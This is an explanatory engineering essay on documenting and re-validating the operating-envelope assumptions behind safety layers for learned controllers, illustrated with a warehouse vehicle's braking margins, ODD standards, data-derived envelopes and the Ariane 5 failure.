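# Documenting and re-validating the operating assumptions of safety layers around learned controllers

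## What is an operating-envelope assumption, and why does a safety layer depend on it?

A safety layer is a mechanism between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks the controller's commands and changes, blocks or replaces those that would lead to harm. Engineers have put safety layers on aircraft, cars, drones, walking robots and factory arms. These layers are most useful where the controller is too complicated to verify directly. This is usually true of learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. The layer is simpler than the controller, so engineers can analyse it and derive a guarantee about how the deployed system will behave, such as that the vehicle will not hit an obstacle or the aircraft will not fly into the ground.

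A safety layer's guarantee depends on facts about the world, such as how much force the brakes deliver, how quickly the sensors report and how much grip the floor offers. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which engineers claim the guarantee holds (road-vehicle and aviation documents call a written envelope an operational design domain, or ODD). An operating-envelope assumption is a checkable statement about the system or its surroundings that must be true for the guarantee to hold. Engineers can keep these statements in an assumption register, a maintained list that gives each assumption's value, evidence, check and owner, and the claims that depend on it. Re-validation means checking later, with new evidence, that an assumption made at design time is still true. Much of that evidence is field data, meaning measurements and event records from the system in real use.

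The vocabulary varies widely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, lists more than a dozen names for the same parts, including "safety filtering" and "sandboxing" for what the layer does.

### A vehicle in a warehouse

A small vehicle carries goods through a warehouse at 3 m/s. A neural network steers it and sets its speed. A braking layer measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and applies the brakes fully when that distance becomes too short. Full braking is the vehicle's fallback controller, the simple and trusted controller or stopping manoeuvre that a safety layer switches to.

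The layer needs 0.3 s to react, and the designers assume that the vehicle then slows at 4 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 3 × 0.3 + 9/8 = 2.03 m.

The designers add a margin and set the layer to brake at 2.3 m. The extra 27 cm would cover a deceleration as low as about 3.2 m/s², or a reaction time as long as 0.39 s, though not both together.

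### Switching to a fallback

The older of the two main designs switches control from one controller to another. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described an early version called Simplex. It addressed factory software that nobody dared to upgrade because a faulty change could halt production. Simplex keeps the system safe while a new module runs, even if that module has errors. The two controllers may behave quite differently as long as both meet the safety requirements. Crenshaw (2008) describes the general idea as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

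Hobbs and colleagues set out the procedure for each control step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The layer uses a model of the vehicle to compute the state that this command would produce.
3. The layer checks whether the fallback controller could still prevent harm from that state. It can look the state up in a set that engineers computed beforehand, or it can simulate the fallback from there and test whether the path stays clear and ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill.
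4. If the state passes, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

A runtime monitor is a program that makes such a check during operation. The demand rate is how often the controller's behaviour forces the layer to act.

The third step depends on the difference between the constraint set and the safe set. The constraint set contains all states that break no rule at the moment, and the safe set is the part of it from which the system can stay within the rules indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. That car is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. For the warehouse vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, ignoring reaction time, the safe set contains the speeds for which v ≤ √(2ad), where a is the assumed deceleration. A wrong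 value for a therefore moves the boundary of the safe set.

The assumed braking deceleration can also affect the design through the look-ahead. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) includes the condition that a filter which relies on braking must look further ahead than the stopping time under maximum braking. The warehouse vehicle takes 0.75 s to stop at 4 m/s² and 1.5 s at 2 m/s², so a one-second look-ahead would be long enough only in the first case.

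The F-16 fighter has a switching layer that has saved lives, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The primary controller is the pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and flies that manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its requirements also define part of its operating envelope by listing conditions in which the manoeuvre must not start, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight at too low a speed.

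### Filtering the command

The other main design keeps the learned controller in charge and adjusts its commands. At each step, the layer searches for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. A command is permitted if it keeps the system's state in a set from which safety can be maintained. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering.

Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the warehouse vehicle, again without reaction time, h = 2ad − v² will do: it is positive exactly when the vehicle can still stop. The filter then requires that h fall no faster than γh, where γ is a constant that sets how abruptly the filter acts. Far from the boundary h is large and the rule hardly binds. On the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all. If c is the commanded acceleration, negative for braking, the rule becomes

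c ≤ γ(2ad − v²)/(2v) − a.

At the boundary the first term vanishes and only full braking at a satisfies the inequality. A command that already satisfies it passes untouched.

The closest permitted command can still be far from the original. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) fitted a safety filter to a full-size car and told a professional driver to steer out of a marked corridor. At each step, the filter tests 129 candidate commands and applies the nearest one that passes, or switches to a recovery controller if none does. It changed the driver's commands 84.1% of the time and often reversed the steering near the boundary. The car stayed within the corridor in every session.

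As Hobbs and colleagues formulate them, both designs work with any primary controller but need a model of the machine. Switching uses the model to predict where the fallback controller would take the machine, and filtering uses it to decide which commands to permit.

### From the model to the floor

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, defines exactly how guarantees depend on assumptions. It separates two kinds of guarantee that engineers commonly call by one name. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, which a proof or a computation can establish without any physical machine. An operational guarantee is a claim about the real system in its real surroundings, which observation can prove false. An assumption links the two. It must be a statement that could be true or false,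 which rules out phrases such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

Their relation reads

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and u stands for the whole combination of w, e, m and x. In words: if the model has the property, and if the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the property too.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
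|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the stopping-distance formula with v = 3, t = 0.3 and a = 4 |
| x | material from the design phase | records of brake tests |
| w | the real system | this vehicle, with its tyres and brakes |
| e | the conditions it meets in use | the floor today, the load, the obstacles |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee | in the model, braking at 2.3 m stops the vehicle in time |
| A | the assumptions | deceleration of at least 4 m/s², reaction within 0.3 s, speed of at most 3 m/s, correct distance readings |
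| G | the operational guarantee | the vehicle does not strike a stationary obstacle |

The proof covers only the first part of the relation, and further work on the formula cannot show that the floor is dry.

All four components depend on some of the same assumptions. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example. A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. If a monitor's error rate was estimated on a calibration set, it holds in operation only while the readings follow the same statistical distribution as that set.

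A implies G, but if A is false, G may or may not hold. If the vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², it violates the stated assumption but still stops short of the obstacle, thanks to the 27 cm. Sahin and colleagues observed this on a real car. The accelerations they measured differed from the model's predictions by up to 3.22 m/s² in one direction, yet the car stayed inside its corridor. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, but it is necessary only to the argument, and the good outcome can occur without it. A run of trips without a collision is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions are true.

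Recent work on filters for learned controllers shows how many conditions the assumptions A can include. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot and limits its formal guarantee to a simplified motion model and the obstacles in the current laser scan. The guarantee does not cover hidden obstacles, moving obstacles missing from the model, or arbitrary sensor noise. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a filter around a cruise-control policy with fixed parameters and reports which premises of its theorem the experiments support. The structural premises held on all 90,000 recorded steps, but the premise about the fallback failed on 812 steps, where emergency braking did not satisfy the safety constraint. The paper describes its safety result as empirical because the result also depends on the assumption that the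 fallback controller works whenever the layer calls on it.

### The wet floor

When part of the warehouse floor is wet, the vehicle can slow at only 2 m/s². An obstacle appears ahead, and the layer triggers at 2.3 m, as designed. The vehicle is moving at 3 m/s, so it covers 0.9 m during the 0.3 s of reaction and has 1.4 m left for braking. It now needs 2.25 m to brake, which increases the full stopping distance from 2.03 m to 3.15 m. The vehicle hits the obstacle at √(9 − 2 × 2 × 1.4), or about 1.8 m/s.

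The layer worked as designed, but its safe set contained states from which the real vehicle could not stop in time. At 1.4 m from an obstacle, a vehicle that decelerates at 4 m/s² can stop from any speed up to 3.3 m/s, but on the wet floor that limit falls to 2.4 m/s.

A filter has the same weakness, although its tuning can hide it. With γ at 3 per second and a at 4 m/s², the inequality first requires braking about 2.1 m from the obstacle, too late for a vehicle that needs 2.25 m to stop. With γ at 1 per second, braking begins gently at 4.1 m and the vehicle stops in time even on the wet floor. Both braking points leave out the reaction time. The lower γ was chosen for a smooth ride, and no document mentions that it also protects the vehicle. An engineer who later raises γ for a faster response will remove that protection.

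Sahin and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They computed one filter for a friction coefficient of 0.92, a value typical of their dry test surface, and ran it 30 times at each of several levels of grip. The car never left its corridor at 0.92 but left it in every run at 0.6 and 0.4, with no change except the grip. As a stress test, they deliberately tuned the driving controller so badly that it failed every time without a filter, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary vehicle would crash.

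A second experiment gave wrong friction values to a filter that takes friction as an input. Errors of about 0.1 did no harm. With the true value at 0.72, a filter set to 0.92 failed in 73% of runs, and one set to 0.52 failed in 17%. Setting the value too high overestimates the car's grip, so the filter intervenes less often when it should intervene more. The tests on the real car covered only dry pavement and settings close to the true value, so the failures were shown only in simulation.

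A pessimistic estimate could also cause failures when cornering at the limit, but straight-line braking is simpler. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) analyses a vehicle that repeatedly brakes within a fixed distance and chooses its entry speed from an estimate of its own deceleration. The stopping calculation is safe in every episode as long as the estimate does not exceed the true value. The assumption for the warehouse vehicle should therefore read "at least 4 m/s²". With only "4 m/s²", it would be unclear whether a measurement of 5 m/s² violates the assumption.

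A worst-case assumption protects against more conditions, but it can still be wrong. With 2 m/s² in the formula and the same margin, the layer would brake at about 3.4 m and the wet floor would not cause a collision. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general method, which adds a bounded disturbance to the model and proves safety for every disturbance within the bound. The bound is then an assumption too, and a patch of oil can exceed it. A more cautious layer also intervenes more often. A vehicle that brakes for every shelf end within 3.4 m will annoy the people who work around it, and they may find a way to disable the layer. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" because of this risk. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

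### Three kinds of failure

When the vehicle hits an obstacle despite its safety layer, engineers cannot tell from the collision alone which of three possible causes is responsible. Each cause requires different work.

The safety layer may itself be faulty. For example, a programming error could delay the brake command, or a sensor could freeze and keep reporting a clear aisle. Hobbs and colleagues describe this problem as "who checks the checker?" They point to simple switching logic, mathematical proof, and checks on the layer's inputs, such as whether a component still sends its regular signal and whether a reading is plausible.

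The assumption may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the brake tests took place on rough concrete, but the warehouse has a smooth painted floor that never allowed braking at more than 2 m/s². The vehicle was then unsafe from its first day, even though the code is correct. Reviewing the software will not uncover this, but brake tests on the actual floor before release would.

An assumption can also be true at first and become false later. For example, the floor may have allowed braking at 4 m/s² at commissioning, but since then the tyres have worn, a roof has begun to leak, or the cleaning contractor has changed the polish. The release tests were sound, and so was the safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use). Only re-validation against field data can catch this kind of failure before it causes an accident.

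An event log distinguishes the first cause from the other two. If it shows a brake command within 0.3 s of the vehicle reaching 2.3 m, and a deceleration of 2 m/s² afterwards, the layer worked as designed. To tell whether the floor was always slippery or became slippery later, investigators need a record of the deceleration the vehicle achieved on that floor when it entered service.

The line between a faulty layer and a false assumption depends partly on where engineers draw the layer's boundary. If a computer slows under load and the reaction time rises from 0.3 s to 0.5 s, the vehicle needs 2.63 m to stop on a dry floor and hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. The layer is faulty if it includes the computer, but if its designers took the computer's speed as given, their assumption has failed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that learn to act in the physical world, notes that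 excessive delay in perception can invalidate a safety guarantee, and asks that a filter's interface state its response deadlines along with its assumptions about sensing and motion. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose written contracts for learned components that can include sensor quality, time limits and environmental conditions. If such a contract specifies the 0.3 s reaction time, the slowdown is a breach of the contract, whichever team owns the computer.

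## How is an operating envelope specified?

The 0.3 s reaction time is one entry in an envelope specification. The full specification lists the parameters that affect safety, gives a permitted range for each, and states how they depend on one another. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as temperature, rain, dust and brightness, describe the machine's surroundings. Operational parameters, such as speed, altitude and pitch angle, describe its operating state. System health parameters state which faults and how much wear the machine must tolerate. Where it matters, engineers also record how often each value occurs.

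For the warehouse vehicle, floor condition and lighting are environmental, speed and load are operational, and tyre wear and dirt on the distance sensor belong to system health. The assumption that the vehicle slows at 4 m/s² or more depends on at least floor condition, tyre wear and load.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the parameters and their ranges a taxonomy, and the relations between parameters an ontology. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Ranges are often easy to write down, but relations are much harder, and some are almost impossible to define in advance.

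### Why separate ranges admit too much

Suppose the warehouse vehicle weighs 300 kg empty and its brakes deliver 2,000 N on a dry floor. The warehouse moves heavy goods slowly. Engineers test the vehicle at up to 3 m/s with loads of up to 200 kg, and at up to 1.5 m/s with loads of up to 500 kg. Somebody then writes the envelope as a speed range of 0 to 3 m/s and a load range of 0 to 500 kg.

Each range matches the tests, but together they allow a 500 kg load at 3 m/s, a combination nobody tested. With that load, the vehicle slows at 2,000/800 = 2.5 m/s² and needs 0.9 + 9/5 = 2.7 m to stop. The layer brakes 2.3 m from the obstacle, so the vehicle hits it at 1.4 m/s.

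The tests cover only 70% of the rectangle that the two ranges describe. With ten parameters in five independent pairs like this one, they would cover 17% of the combinations.

A relation closes the gap: loads above 200 kg only at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. Physics offers a more generous one. With speed v and load m in kilograms, the vehicle stops within 2.3 m whenever

0.3v + v²(300 + m)/4000 ≤ 2.3.

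This permits 500 kg at up to 2.7 m/s. It also leaves no safety margin and relies on the formula where no test has confirmed it.

Published envelopes often give a separate range for each variable. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe a drone that uses a learned detector to look for people on a landing pad. Its envelope is an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of 0 to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll angles within 10 degrees of level. These limits come from the training images. People look too small from higher up and too large from lower down. The four ranges allow the drone to fly at 50 m and 10 m/s with 10 degrees of roll, even if no training image came from that combination.

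### Formats for writing it down

Most of the standard formats come from the car industry. In 2020 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published *PAS 1883*, a fast-track specification that it planned to withdraw once a full standard covered the same content. The international standards body, ISO, included that content in ISO 34503 (2023). BSI then reused the number for *PAS 1883:2025*, a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples and a fuller account of the grammar.

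ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of terms for defining an operating envelope and rules for using them. Its main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Under scenery, the standard describes the drivable area by type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. This shared vocabulary lets a supplier and a customer compare two envelopes entry by entry. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, object that such standards typically rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange the finished definitions, so they are hard to connect to automated testing.

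OpenODD addresses the exchange problem. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD defines a data model independent of file type, so engineers can write an envelope as structured text (YAML), as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios, and translate between them. Its rules include or exclude particular conditions, so the limit on heavy loads at high speed would be an exclusion rule.

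An earlier concept paper from ASAM required the format to be "measurable and verifiable" as well as readable by people and machines. Measurability is hard to achieve. Torens and colleagues point out that an engineer can easily write "cobblestone" into an envelope, but a sensor may not reliably distinguish cobblestone from concrete. One remedy they describe is a language that defines each term by measurements, so that "light rain" means the droplet size and the rain rate both stay below stated limits.

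Skoglund and colleagues built their own format with Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. They turned the ISO hierarchy into a template in which every entry has a type and, where useful, a permitted range and a default. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever writes the specification must choose left or right. The template caps speed limits at 30, and entering 31 produced an error. A template can also make one entry depend on another, such as requiring lanes wider than 2.6 m if trucks are present.

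The format is restrictive, so only listed conditions lie inside the envelope. A permissive format would include everything except listed exclusions. The choice matters most for conditions the author forgot. If the author never mentioned wet floors, they lie outside a restrictive envelope but inside a permissive one.

The researchers judge that the Pkl format meets five of their eight criteria fully and three partly. The template does not refer directly to the ISO hierarchy, so someone has to preserve the meaning of each term by hand, and tracing changes requires outside tools. As with every format, the automatic checks only compare a file with a template, so a file can pass all of them and still give the wrong speed limit for the actual road.

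*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) gives a formal mathematical model of the conditions in which a vehicle operates and of their relation to the ODD, because loose terminology had produced many overlapping names. Christensen and colleagues object that this framework cannot handle constraints on combinations of parameters. They also criticise convex polytopes (flat-sided regions without dents or holes) because these cannot represent curved relations. The braking relation above contains v², so it is curved and a polytope could only approximate it.

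### The whole machine and its learned component

Aviation engineers use two terms where the car industry often uses one. The operational domain covers all foreseeable conditions in which the whole aircraft should fulfil its missions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of that domain that engineers allocate to a component. For example, an aircraft may fly by day and by night, while its learned component works only by day.

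Kaakai and colleagues carry the allocation one level further, using a learned component for takeoff as an example. The component consists of a trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component's envelope runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In the example, too few takeoff records exist from below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. The surrounding software must then keep inputs from lower airfields away from the model, and can pass them to an alternative function.

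The envelope in use can also differ from the written one. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Readers cannot tell from the specification alone whether the designers meant to exclude these aircraft or missed a requirement, in which case the true upper limit is nearer Mach 0.5.

A safety layer needs its own envelope. Suppose the warehouse vehicle also drives out to a loading dock in daylight, but all the network's training images show lamplit aisles. The dock is inside the vehicle's domain but outside the network's. The braking layer's envelope has to include the dock, because the network is more likely to misjudge an obstacle there. If the layer's distance sensor fails in direct sunlight, the vehicle loses its protection at the dock, where it needs that protection most.

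### Where a data point can fall

Once engineers have specified an envelope, they can classify each input by where it falls relative to the envelope. Kaakai and colleagues define the categories below. The examples use the takeoff model's envelope, which covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | correct data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
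| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits together, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | limits that do not occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists |
| Outlier | a point outside the envelope | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | an outside point that a data error has moved inside | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, after a scaling error turned it into 2,000 ft |
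| Novelty | a point inside only because the envelope lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Whether an operating condition is nominal or an edge case depends on which system's envelope the engineer is considering. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component around it, whose envelope extends below sea level.

Novelties are the hardest category to detect. In the example, the envelope omits air temperature, so the model receives an acceptable Mach number and altitude and responds as it would to a different flight condition. The wet floor in the warehouse is also a novelty if the envelope lists only speed, load and distance, because all three are in range when the vehicle hits the obstacle. Kaakai and colleagues warn that operational monitoring may miss such data, because engineers who could detect the missing feature would already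 have made it a parameter. Inliers are almost as hard to detect, although a second, independent sensor can reveal them.

Engineers usually discover these cases in testing, in reviews of the envelope or in records from service, then add a parameter or change a range. The scheme comes from an industry committee, and its main support is agreement among practitioners and trial applications such as collision avoidance. Kaakai and colleagues have not yet shown formally that the categories cover every possible case.

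### Deriving an envelope from data

Experts usually write the envelope early in development. This works well when they understand the machine and its surroundings, and it lets them include conditions the machine hasn't yet encountered, such as its first winter. They have more trouble with relations between conditions that haven't been worked out. An envelope derived from recorded data can capture some of those relations, because combinations that never occur leave gaps in the records.

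The simplest way to derive an envelope is to take the convex hull of the recorded points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the warehouse, the hull would contain the straight line between 200 kg at 3 m/s and 500 kg at 1.5 m/s, including untested combinations such as 300 kg at 2.5 m/s. If the recorded points surrounded a dangerous region, the hull would include that region too.

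Christensen and colleagues propose a method that follows the data more closely. Engineers first separate the records that belong in the envelope from those they know lie outside it. They set aside a random share of the inside records for later. They merge repeated records of the same condition, so an hour in a parking bay does not count as thousands of observations. The remaining inside records become the anchor points.

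Each anchor gives its surroundings an affinity, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. For one parameter, an anchor at xᵢ with width σᵢ gives a point x the affinity

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)).

The method then combines the contributions of all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

A point scores highly if it lies very near one anchor or fairly near several.

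For example, an envelope might have two anchors, at 0 and 2, each with width 1. At the midpoint, 1, each anchor contributes exp(−1/2) = 0.61, so the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 4, the nearer anchor contributes exp(−2) = 0.135 and the farther one almost nothing, so the affinity is 0.14. If engineers count every point with an affinity of at least 0.5 as inside, the envelope runs from about −1.2 to 3.2, well past the outermost observations.

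The widths determine how far the envelope reaches, so the method computes them from the data. For each anchor it finds the distance to the nearest other anchor, and it takes the median of these distances, d̃, as the unit of length. With N anchors and the default settings, the variance in one dimension is close to

σᵢ² = (ln N) · d̃² · exp(−dᵢ/d̃),

where dᵢ is the anchor's own nearest distance. Anchors in crowded regions get wide kernels that bridge the small gaps between them, and isolated anchors get narrow ones. In the example N = 2 and both distances are 2, which gives a width of 1.01, almost exactly the value used above.

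Engineers then take the points they know to be outside the envelope and choose a ceiling for their affinity. While any of these points exceeds the ceiling, the program takes the one with the highest affinity, finds the anchor that contributes most to it, and multiplies that anchor's variance by a fixed factor below 1. Suppose that 4 is a known outside point, the ceiling is 0.1 and the factor is 0.8. One step reduces the affinity at 4 from 0.14 to 0.08. It also lowers the affinity at 1 from 0.85 to 0.82, so excluding a dangerous point slightly reduces support elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes.

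In the last step, the engineers choose the threshold using the records they set aside. If they accept that 10% of valid conditions will fall outside the envelope, and they have 99 records, they sort the records by affinity and use the tenth-lowest value as the threshold. A future valid record then has at most a 10% probability of falling below it. This bound holds only if there is no distribution shift between these records and future ones, and it does not limit how many invalid conditions the envelope admits.

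### How well the derived envelopes match

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial envelopes whose true shape they knew. They scored each result by dividing the area shared by the derived and true envelopes by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method scored 0.86 on an envelope made of two separate discs, and the convex hull scored 0.49. On a banana-shaped envelope, the kernel method scored 0.78 and the hull 0.34. On a ring, the kernel method scored 0.89 and the hull 0.90, but the hull filled in the hole, while the kernel method's errors lay close to the true edge.

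Established statistical methods did at least as well as the kernel method. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, was slightly better at separating inside points from outside points on all five test envelopes. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the kernel method is more accurate. Its main advantage for a safety case is that the same records always produce the same envelope, regardless of their order.

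In the test with five parameters, the kernel method with a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points that lay outside the true envelope. This is concerning because real envelopes can have many more parameters. Calibrating the threshold largely fixed the problem. In a separate test that included the five-parameter envelope, the calibrated method rejected at least 93.6% of outside points.

The researchers then used data from two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that avoids other aircraft by climbing or descending and one that turns left or right. The method built its envelopes from 622,110 recorded states for the first system and 385,925 for the second. With a threshold that allowed 10% false exclusions, over 99% of the test points it accepted lay inside the known envelopes, compared with 79% and 74% of all test points. However, the method accepted only 59% and 46% of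 the points inside the known envelopes, because large parts of those envelopes contained no recorded states.

Those known envelopes are lists of separate ranges, so matching them well is weak evidence that the method captures relations between variables. In a more informative experiment, the researchers cut a dangerous region out of the vertical system's envelope, where the altitude difference is at most 300 feet and the closest approach is at most 8 seconds away. The convex hull accepted 55% of held-out points from that region, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's figure fell to 0.55% once the researchers had marked the region's recorded points as outside the envelope.

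A derived envelope shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. Suppose the warehouse vehicle crosses a wet patch at 3 m/s every day and no obstacle ever appears there. If its logs include floor wetness, those trips become anchor points, and the envelope includes the wet floor. A safe but rare condition, such as a half-empty warehouse during stocktaking, may fall outside it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend the method as a supplement to expert work. They did not test it with mislabelled records or conditions that change after development. Experts still have to exclude dangers that have never occurred in the data.

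### When people describe the wrong domain

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, raise the more basic objection that engineers describe a domain in human terms, such as road layout, markings and rain, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The human description works for a conventional component because designers build the part to withstand a stated range of conditions, and a simple sensor can check whether conditions are within that range. It also works for a human operator, who understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers do. Neither reason applies to a learned component. Fog is difficult for people but may not be difficult for the network, and something that people hardly notice may make it fail.

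They give the example of an image classifier that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of the person's path. In their view, a tighter description, more edge cases and more training data would close a few gaps but not remove the mismatch, and could give engineers false confidence.

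Ryan and McDermid propose to start from the human description of the domain and then analyze the trained model to find the conditions in which it works. Engineers would compare the two domains and handle the gaps with other safety measures or with monitors. They would retrain only when a gap is serious and no other measure deals with it better. The proposal is a two-page position paper without an experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is. Somebody would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use. Each retraining could also change the model's actual domain and force engineers to repeat the work.

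Data-derived envelopes partly address this objection because they can reveal relations that experts did not foresee, and nobody has to explain why certain conditions occur together. But people still choose the parameters, and the kernel method cannot find a boundary in floor reflectivity if nobody records reflectivity. People also choose how to measure distance. In the test on the horizontal collision-avoidance system, the method treated bearings of −180 and +180 degrees as far apart, although they are the same direction.

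The larger gap is that the kernel method uses no information about the learned component. Two networks with the same operating records get the same envelope, even if one fails in dim light and the other on shiny floors. Engineers could narrow this gap by running the network on test data and marking the conditions in which it failed as outside the envelope, though the result would still be limited by the choice of parameters. Christensen and colleagues did not try this; they defined their excluded region by altitude and time.

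How much this matters depends on the component's inputs. The collision-avoidance systems take a few quantities, such as altitude difference and closing time, so the recorded parameters are close to what the network receives. A camera image contains far more information than any list of parameters. The drone's designers converted their detector's requirements into limits on altitude, speed and tilt, but left image brightness and time of day for later.

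Ryan and McDermid's objection applies less to the warehouse vehicle's braking layer than to the network that steers it, because the layer's guarantee depends on speed, distance, reaction time and deceleration, which people can name and measure. If a second neural network estimated the distance from camera images, the objection would apply to the layer as well.

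## How should assumptions be recorded so that they can be checked later?

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, because of an assumption that had been true of Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the Inquiry Board that Lions chaired. Ariane 5 used almost the same inertial reference system as its predecessor, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion. One of the unit's programs aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main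 computer then treated diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had foreseen this type of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and because they believed these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value well below the limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and it didn't need the alignment program after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the program allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which happened once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 team kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

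Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption, but the source code did not refer to their reasons, and the project had so many documents that outside reviewers had little chance of finding those reasons. The unit's specification did not mention the limit either. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so reviewers who read it had neither of the numbers they needed to compare.

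The shutdown rule's designers also assumed that faults would be random hardware faults, after which a healthy backup can take over. A software error, however, can disable both units at once.

The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about values from the equipment, and compare it with the equipment's restrictions on use. They should also state those restrictions explicitly, include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and keep the justification documents consistent with the code. Reviews should include people from outside the project and examine whether an argument is sound, instead of confirming that a check was done. The European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), added a two-way flow of information in which equipment teams would report how a unit behaves normally and in failure, and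 system teams would report how the rocket uses it in flight.

### The fields of a register entry

A usable entry in an assumption register records the limit, the reasons for it and the conditions of use together. The table below lists nine fields and shows the entries for the warehouse vehicle's braking assumption.

| Field | What it records | Braking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | a sentence that measurements can prove false, and the conditions it covers | Deceleration falls below 4 m/s² in at most 1 of 10,000 stops (full braking, loads up to 200 kg, speeds up to 3 m/s) |
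| Value and margin | the design value, and how far reality can depart from it before harm occurs | 4 m/s²; the 27 cm margin covers about 3.2 m/s² if the reaction time stays within 0.3 s |
| Evidence | tests or data, with their date and conditions | 400 full-brake stops at commissioning with 200 kg on a dry floor and new tyres: mean 4.5 m/s², standard deviation 0.1, lowest 4.2 |
| Dependent claims | guarantees and settings that rely on the value | no collision with a stationary obstacle; braking at 2.3 m; the 3 m/s speed limit |
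| Consequence if false | what happens, and how badly | impact at 0.8 m/s if the vehicle slows at 3 m/s², and at 1.8 m/s if it slows at 2 m/s² |
| Measurable sign | a quantity that somebody can log | average deceleration between brake engagement and standstill, from the accelerometer |
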